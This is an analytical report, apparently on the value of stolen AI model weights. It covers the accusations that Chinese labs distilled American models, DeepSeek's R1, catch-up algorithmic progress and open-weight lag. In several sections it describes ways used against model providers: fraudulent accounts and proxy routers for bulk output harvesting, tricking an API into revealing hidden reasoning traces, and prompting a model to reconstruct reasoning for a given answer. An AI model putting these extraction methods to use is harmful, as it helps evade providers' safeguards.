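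Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees about the head start but thinks followers could manage without it. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The process was less efficient and the result a little odd, but it worked. According to Millidge, developers usually struggle to build varied environments, check answers reliably and stop the model from cheating, and they have to solve these problems themselves. Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and so has both relevant knowledge and a stake in the question.

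Lambert, whose view is close to Millidge's, thinks distillation matters less as developers scale up reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning then accounts for less of the final performance. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a model moves into a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead.

### How much followers depend on it

CNAS reads the evidence differently, arguing that competent firms in a cutthroat market wouldn't invest so much in distillation if it didn't help. That is reasonable, but the firms may have spent so little that a modest improvement would justify it. Even at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, while CNAS puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

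CNAS also points out that China has a relatively undeveloped industry for expert-written training data, which suggests that its developers get such data from American models instead. Millidge replies that American developers pay firms such as Scale and Mercor for experts' worked solutions, while Chinese developers distil because it is cheaper. China has plenty of experts and could quickly build the same industry if it had to. If Millidge is right, Chinese developers could still follow American ones without access to their models, but doing so would cost more and take some months longer, though nobody has tested how many.

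A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, and compare the results. CNAS explains that no outside analyst has done this because outsiders can't get the Chinese developer's baseline model, its private training data or the distilled data, which is scattered across the American companies that served it. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and, based on a projection from Epoch AI, more than $1 billion by 2027.

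The answer might also go out of date quickly. CNAS expects a borrowed grader to have a very different effect on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on problems that take 10 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds that the benefit probably varies with the skill, the student model's architecture and the developer's ability to fit the data into its own training. The developers could run smaller versions of the test, and may well have, but they have little reason to publish the results.

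Even SCSP, which wants stronger measures against distillation, accepts that benchmark trends can't replace the experiment. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list several other American contributions to Chinese models, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments and researchers returning from the United States.

If Chinese developers slowed sharply after losing their supply of answers, that would be only weak evidence that they had depended on it, because the United States is tightening its chip controls at the same time. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic named, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas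 computing. The chip shortage alone could therefore explain a late model from Moonshot.

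## DeepSeek and the accusations of distillation

Both sides of the argument about distillation cite DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. It released two models within a month that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost, and OpenAI almost immediately accused it of distilling. If OpenAI was right, DeepSeek's success depended on access to other companies' models, but if DeepSeek caught up through its own engineering, a company like it would gain little by stealing weights.

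### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose chat model, in December 2024. It has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company said it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall but trailed both at recalling facts in English.

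DeepSeek calculated its famous cost figure of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounted for about 96% of the hours. Post-training took 5,000 hours, or about $10,000. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the total left out earlier research and trial runs comparing architectures, algorithms and data.

The costs DeepSeek left out were probably much larger than those it counted. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs for released models. Epoch AI also found that final runs were a minority of spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their budgets before listing on the stock market. If DeepSeek's share was also a tenth, the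 computing behind V3 would have cost about $56 million, excluding salaries.

The chip-hours are believable. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that the V3 run took about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which the cluster could have completed in 55 days at about 23% of its theoretical speed. Some people doubted the figure because Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much computing and performed much worse. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's better algorithms, including many architectural innovations that Llama lacked. Falling costs were also normal for the industry. *DeepSeek Don't Panic* reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a seven-month-old model should cost less than half as much as the original did.

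DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model further, mostly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that this training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth as many as V3's pre-training, and cost around $1 million. The model would have generated about 2 trillion tokens of its own attempts during the training. DeepSeek later gave a lower cost of $294,000.

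OpenAI has not disclosed what o1 cost to train. Epoch AI used R1 as a rough baseline for o1 because the two models had very similar benchmark scores, but warned that o1 may have been a different size. If the baseline is roughly right, any company with a good base model and a few million dollars could add reasoning as good as o1's if its engineers knew how.

R1's release sent the American stock market down sharply. Commentators disagree about how close R1 was to the frontier. SCSP, using a chart of Epoch's index, put the best Chinese model about 3 points behind the best American one in January 2025. A LessWrong post, *GPT-5*, described R1 as a good but ordinary model, "substantially behind the frontier".

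### OpenAI's accusation and DeepSeek's answer

OpenAI made its accusation in the same month. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had closed the accounts responsible, but it declined to detail its evidence against DeepSeek. According to Lambert in Interconnects, the specific charge was that DeepSeek had tricked OpenAI's API into revealing the reasoning traces that o1 normally hides.

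DeepSeek's fullest reply came in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company told the referees R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The company acknowledged that V3's base model was trained on web data and so had absorbed any AI-written text already there. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), another version of the paper, it added that some of those web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it had not included such material on purpose.

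The experiment behind the reply is stronger evidence than the reply itself. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding it only for correct results. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the model had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Its score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

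R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so the team started again from the base model to train R1. They first fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. The model's scores at three points in training show which skills needed examples. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and Arena-Hard compares its answers to difficult user requests with another model's.

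| Test | R1-Zero (no examples) | After the first examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Arena-Hard (user requests) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 92.3% |

Training on examples did little for mathematics and science. The final R1 beat R1-Zero by 2 points on AIME and scored lower on GPQA. R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero on the other two tests, and most of that gain came in training stages that involved examples. If DeepSeek used a rival's answers, they were most likely in the data that taught R1 to be a pleasant assistant. Some of that data came from V3's fine-tuning set, which DeepSeek has not published. DeepSeek's denials cover copied reasoning and the pre-training data, so they don't rule out this possibility.

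Outside researchers mostly accepted the account of how R1 learned to reason. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature* that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the paper's referees, couldn't be certain that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples, but thought other groups' replications showed that it probably hadn't needed any. Millidge notes that Microsoft also deliberately developed reasoning from scratch in a recent model, though he doubts that the company could have removed every reasoning trace from its training text, because the internet is now full of them. The same doubt applies more weakly to V3, whose base model had also seen many worked solutions online.

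### What the American companies disclosed in 2026

More detailed accusations followed a year later. In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees using third-party routers, which hide where a request comes from, to reach its models. The Taipei Times (2026) adds that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect outputs automatically, and that the memo suggested OpenAI's attempts to block them had not solved the problem. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

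Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which SCSP says ran from 22 April to 5 June.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the four | Main targets |
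|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.3% | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 7% | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 29% | coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 64% | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic said it had linked the traffic to the three companies it named in February through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata in the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's distillation while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within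 24 hours.

That is fairly good evidence that employees of these companies collected Claude's outputs in bulk. The counts are less certain. Anthropic says some proxy services mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts. Assigning requests to campaigns therefore took judgment, and Anthropic hasn't published the data that would let others check it. The traffic also looks ordinary at the level of a single account. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, spread over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. SCSP treats all these figures as allegations by the provider.

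Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion too. It argued that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that this strengthened the case for the chip export controls it had long supported. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a notably sceptical reaction online, where commentators pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused of overreaching in its data collection, including in a case over scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg adds that in 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. This history may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it isn't evidence about the accuracy of its logs.

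DeepSeek's tiny share of the exchanges surprised people who had considered it the main suspect. Lambert called its 150,000 exchanges negligible for the company's next big model and guessed that they came from a small team that most of the training staff didn't know about. He suspected that Anthropic had listed DeepSeek first because Americans had heard of it.

The count of 150,000 exchanges may understate what DeepSeek obtained. If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, the total is 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. The upper figure is close to the 4 billion used to train the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, so that much data could teach a narrow skill. But many of the exchanges were probably much shorter, since some asked Claude only to grade an answer. The count also omits whatever DeepSeek got from OpenAI and Google or through accounts that Anthropic missed.

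One of DeepSeek's techniques shows an interest in reasoning. Its prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out steps that could have led there, which produces a plausible reasoning trace even when the provider hides the real one. But Anthropic gave no dates for this activity, so we can't tell from its disclosure how DeepSeek trained R1 more than a year before the disclosure.

### The American government's advisory

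The White House backed the companies' charge in an April 2026 memo, saying it had information that foreign entities, principally in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns with tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as American companies get better at detecting and stopping distillation.

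In the same week, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gave senators a more cautious assessment. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up. Toner thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including innovation by Chinese engineers.

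NSA, CISA and the FBI went much further on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

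The agencies based their claim about strategy on an inference, writing that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is central. But a company can do something on a large scale without depending on it. The agencies described the scale as "billions of tokens", and a billion tokens is less than a hundredth of one percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That comparison doesn't show that distillation was unimportant, because distilled tokens are far more useful for training than web text. To show that distillation is central, the agencies would need evidence of how much worse the models would have been without it, and they didn't offer any.

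For each company, they listed the American models it had used and the skills it had sought. For DeepSeek, they did not say how many exchanges there were or how they knew which answers had gone into which model. They may have good evidence that they can't publish, perhaps from intercepted communications. Outsiders can still check whether the models' release dates fit the list of source models.

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025 (*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, 2025), a revised R1 on 28 May, and further versions of V3 in August and late 2025.

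| American model on the list | Public release | Earliest DeepSeek model it could plausibly have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | original V3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | original V3 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3 update of August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3 update of August 2025 |
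| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3 updates of late 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3 updates of late 2025 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI product. If the first means GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, then three of the 12 models existed when DeepSeek released the original R1. None of the three is a reasoning model, and o1, whose hidden traces DeepSeek had supposedly extracted, is not on the list. Four came out after the last version of R1, so they can't have contributed to any version of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period in which the agencies say DeepSeek distilled it.

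The charitable explanation is that the agencies used "R1 and V3" loosely, for everything DeepSeek trained up to the end of 2025, and were careless about the dates. Their list would then be decent evidence that DeepSeek kept distilling new American models as they appeared, but very little evidence about the two releases that made the company famous. Other entries suggest that whoever compiled the lists was not very selective. The advisory is about the extraction of "restricted" capabilities, yet it lists GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, among Moonshot's sources.

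The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. At the illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would have cost DeepSeek $150,000, under 3% of the published total. The research spending that the figure also omitted was probably hundreds of times larger than that $150,000. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equivalent data itself, but they did not estimate that amount.

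### The replies

The Next Web reports that none of the six accused companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. DeepSeek's exchanges with the *Nature* referees remain the only detailed answer any of them has given to the accusations.

Chinese officials have replied more often, but they have not addressed the specific evidence. The embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The day after the agencies published their advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that Mao had not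 read the reports in question.

The commerce ministry gave a more substantial response on the same day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes its spokesperson calling the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American firms also use. The spokesperson said some of those firms had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It defended distillation more than it denied that Chinese firms had done it, and it did not address the use of false accounts to evade a ban, the part of the American complaint that ordinary industry practice doesn't excuse.

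### What the episode implies for theft

If DeepSeek reached the frontier by its own engineering, stealing the best American model on sale in January 2025 would have put it about 3 points ahead of R1, a lead of two or three months at 14 points a year. Losing access to American APIs would hardly have changed that lead, because DeepSeek would still have had R1.

If DeepSeek and the others have stayed close by distilling, their lag depends on how much access they have to American models, and American companies could lengthen it by blocking them. If losing access pushed a follower from four months behind to six, stealing a released model would be worth 1.75 point-years to it instead of 0.78.

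The evidence favours engineering over distillation as the explanation for R1. R1-Zero learned contest mathematics from rewards alone, and other groups have used the same method successfully. V3's design can explain its low cost, according to Epoch AI. Several other laboratories also built reasoning models soon after o1 appeared, which Epoch AI compares to runners breaking the four-minute mile once somebody had shown it was possible. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, the blogger thezvi argued that R1 had been lucky in its timing and publicity, but still considered it the product of excellent engineering.

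The timing of China's progress suggests the same. By SCSP's approximate figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns they describe from late 2024 onwards, so most of the catching up came before the campaigns, and the gap grew during their first year. This is suggestive at best, because Chinese developers may have distilled a lot before American companies began looking for it, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

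The evidence of dependence on distillation is stronger for later models from other companies. MiniMax and Alibaba made tens of millions of requests, enough to matter in post-training. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows how much it valued the latest answers. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and SCSP scores K3 at 158, only 5 points behind that model. This doesn't prove that the companies would have fallen far behind without Claude, but they evidently thought its answers were worth the trouble of managing thousands of fake accounts.

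Some followers probably depend on distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most, because large firms such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. If so, a cut-off would raise the value of stolen weights more for MiniMax or Moonshot than for ByteDance. DeepSeek is also an independent lab, but its published methods and its small share of the Claude traffic suggest that it would cope better than most.

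Help with hardware is another possible explanation, alongside engineering and distillation. The House Select Committee on the CCP told the Commerce Department that records it had obtained from Nvidia showed that Nvidia's support had let DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1". If this help was important, R1's closeness depended partly on American technology that neither distillation nor stolen weights would have supplied.

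## Copying methods rather than models

R1 is the best-known case of a company rebuilding a rival's capability largely through its own engineering, but a small academic team had done something similar in biology several years earlier. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won the CASP14 prediction contest. DeepMind at first described the design only in outline, so the academics knew its main ingredients but not its exact architecture, training objective or training tricks. According to Epoch AI, they still got close within seven months. They published their own system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full paper. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% for structural accuracy against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, using about half as much training compute.

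OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect on language models. Within months of its September 2024 preview, several other developers had reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek's R1 and perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so a thief inside its network could have learned the method before any imitator.

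In both cases the announcement was a large part of the help, because researchers with more ideas than they had computing power to test learned from it which one was worth funding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may also partly infer a model's architecture from its benchmark results, outputs and response speed, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Open models reveal much more because anyone can inspect the released files. DeepSeek has also published its own inventions, including a way to cut the memory a model needs for long texts.

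People carry methods too, and Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that they move between companies all the time. Some are accused of theft. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, that March on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk describe several recent lawsuits in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* in which companies accuse employees of taking model-related secrets in their last days on the job and moving straight to a competitor.

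### Catch-up algorithmic progress

Better methods let followers reach a given capability with less computing power each year, which is called catch-up algorithmic progress. If the first model to reach some score took 10²⁵ operations to train, and another model reaches the same score a year later with 10²⁴, the rate is tenfold a year.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold drop each year. They studied pre-training only. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the research institute MIRI, got much higher figures for 2023 to 2025. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index,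 it fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier one. The median drop in compute across levels was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it.

The method is fragile because only a few models determine each line. One level of the index gave a rate of twofold a year and another gave 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments blamed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, arguing that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor methods, which made them easy to match with less compute. When the author removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the estimate too high, partly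 because developers tune newer models to the tests and partly because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to running. The author and the critic agreed that threefold was too low.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* estimates about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues used much the same method in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and got a median of about tenfold, which they called quite unreliable. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) guesses tenfold, with an interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges weaknesses in earlier work. One of Ho's own papers assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any moment, and another researcher argued that this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on governments' ability to restrain AI,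 still gives a range from threefold to 60-fold.

These rates imply very different lags for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, assuming it can use every improvement as soon as it appears.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 12 months |
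| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Same post, weighted average | 57-fold | 7 months |

Even the fastest rate gives a longer lag than Epoch AI found in early 2026, when open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months. To catch up in six months with a tenth of the compute, followers would need a rate of 100-fold a year. More likely, they put a larger share of their smaller budgets into their biggest training runs. If those runs use a third of the leader's compute, a six-month lag takes only a ninefold rate, close to Ho's guess. Distillation probably shortens the lag as well. The MIRI estimate deliberately includes distilled models, so copied methods account for only part of the catching up it measures.

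### What the followers are copying

A rate of tenfold a year is hard to reconcile with how little the methods seem to have changed. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a millionfold improvement, yet the two designs don't look very different.

Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most algorithmic progress to better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text they have filtered, commissioned or generated with other models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post whose writer admits to having no experience of training language models, gives a rough breakdown of the savings for a small model called nanochat. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The post attributes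 an eightfold saving to better data, sixfold to cheaper hardware, fivefold to better learning algorithms and two and a half times to engineering optimisations. If data matters this much, a follower can't catch up just by reading about methods and must also buy, build or distil the data.

Another explanation is that a few methods improve efficiency more as training runs grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for a measured 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, the main inventions of the period explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding other inventions from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

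They then compared methods at increasing scale. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolating to frontier scale, they attributed 88% of the total efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. Ho finds this persuasive but notes that it extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs of 10²³.

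Both explanations are probably partly true, and both favour developers with more money, because smaller runs get less out of the same method and good data is expensive.

### Why copying leaves a gap

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for the tenfold gap in compute between Anthropic and followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

A follower that learned all of a rival's methods on the day the rival released a model would still have to train its own. Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for that training run, and at 14 ECI points a year the frontier would advance 3.5 points in that time. In practice, the follower also has to find out which methods work, and this is probably why MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

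The leading labs also copy methods. They read academic papers, study open models and hire from weaker competitors, often at much higher pay. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. When both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Economists have found that spillovers between firms are valuable but modest compared with a gap of that size. In one study, a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology was associated with a 2% to 3% rise in a company's own market value.

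This is a good argument that followers won't catch up by copying alone, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could close the gap. It is less informative about whether followers can stay a steady few months behind, which is enough to keep a thief's gain from a released model small.

### Are stolen secrets worth more than stolen weights?

Stolen weights lose their value as the alternatives improve, but a stolen algorithmic secret can improve every model the thief trains until the thief would have learned the secret some other way.

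The point-year scale allows a rough comparison between stealing a method and stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms add a threefold gain, so "effective compute" grows about fifteenfold. If that growth produces the 14-point yearly rise in the ECI, a secret that doubles the thief's effective compute adds about 3.6 points to each new model. If the thief would otherwise have needed a year to learn the secret, the total gain is 3.6 point-years, against 0.78 for the weights of a released model when the alternative trails by four months. The thief therefore gains more from the secret than from the weights if learning it independently would have taken more than about 2.6 months. If the alternative trails by eight months, that threshold rises to a little over ten months. The length of a training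 run doesn't affect this, because the thief would need one whether it stole the method or discovered it.

*Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, argues that stealing the leading companies' methods would be worth a tenfold or larger increase in computing power to China, while stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods used to train it would help it little. Because the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, the essay expected them to pull years ahead if they could keep their methods secret. It makes an exception for models that can automate AI research, whose weights it regards as the most dangerous thing to lose.

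The prediction of a lead lasting years has held up poorly. The essay named reinforcement learning and synthetic data as likely sources of the next breakthrough, but competitors rebuilt o1's use of reinforcement learning within months, and DeepSeek probably did so without stolen methods. A secret that lasts for months can still be worth more than weights, as the calculation shows, but it is worth much less than a permanent tenfold advantage. Less visible methods may stay secret longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

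The thief must also be able to use what it steals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only while the developer has enough training compute to exploit them. Under that model, a thief limited to small training runs would gain nothing from a method designed for large ones. Even a published method can be hard to reproduce. A commenter on the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* recalls that engineers needed a fair amount of effort to get Google's open model Gemma working properly, even though they had a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from.

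Using stolen weights requires none of this. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND studies, described weights in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* as the "unique culmination of many different costly prerequisites", including compute, data and algorithms. A thief who takes the weights gets the benefit of all three for that one model. The argument that stolen secrets are the larger loss is therefore strongest when the thief is a rival with its own large training runs. It also depends on how long the rival would otherwise have taken to find the same methods.

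### When an intruder can take both

Most ways of stealing weights also work for algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to attack such secrets, and all but six come from RAND's earlier study of weights. The experts they consulted thought even amateurs could use several of these, such as exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

Like Banerjee, the commenter who recalled the work on Gemma expects that a thief who reaches the weights can take other secrets too, in this case parts of the code. The commenter guessed that without the code, a thief with only a list of named arrays of numbers would need from many person-months to millions of person-years to get an unfamiliar model working, depending on how unusual its architecture was.

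A thief who steals secrets is much less likely to get the weights too. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, estimates that a significant share of a month's most valuable insights would fit in about a kilobyte of text, while the weights take up around two terabytes. Dean also thinks that roughly 1,000 employees at a leading company could probably reproduce important secrets from memory. A rival can hire or bribe one of them to get those secrets without accessing the servers that hold the weights.

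What a thief gets along with the weights also depends on where the stolen copy was stored. Developers keep copies on research and training systems, where the code and experimental results are likely to be close by, and on servers that answer customers' requests. Some also install models on customers' own machines. A thief who broke into one of those machines would probably get the software that runs the model but learn little about how the developer trained it.

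## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A thief that can't train a strong model of its own has to compare stolen weights with the best model it could download for free. Estimates published in 2026 put that model from five weeks to ten months behind the frontier. Some of this spread is real, because open-weight models are closer to the frontier in some skills than in others. The rest comes from how evaluators define the lag and which tests they use.

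### Measuring a lag

The lag is usually measured as the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag as of 3 December 2026, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

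The gap in points compares the open-weight model with today's best model instead. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking with 368, so K3.1 Pro was 31 points short. (These points are on a different scale from ECI points.)

The lag grows daily until the next strong open-weight model appears, and then it drops. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown since. Measuring on release day therefore gives the smallest lag that model will ever have. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period, which tends to give a larger figure for the same models.

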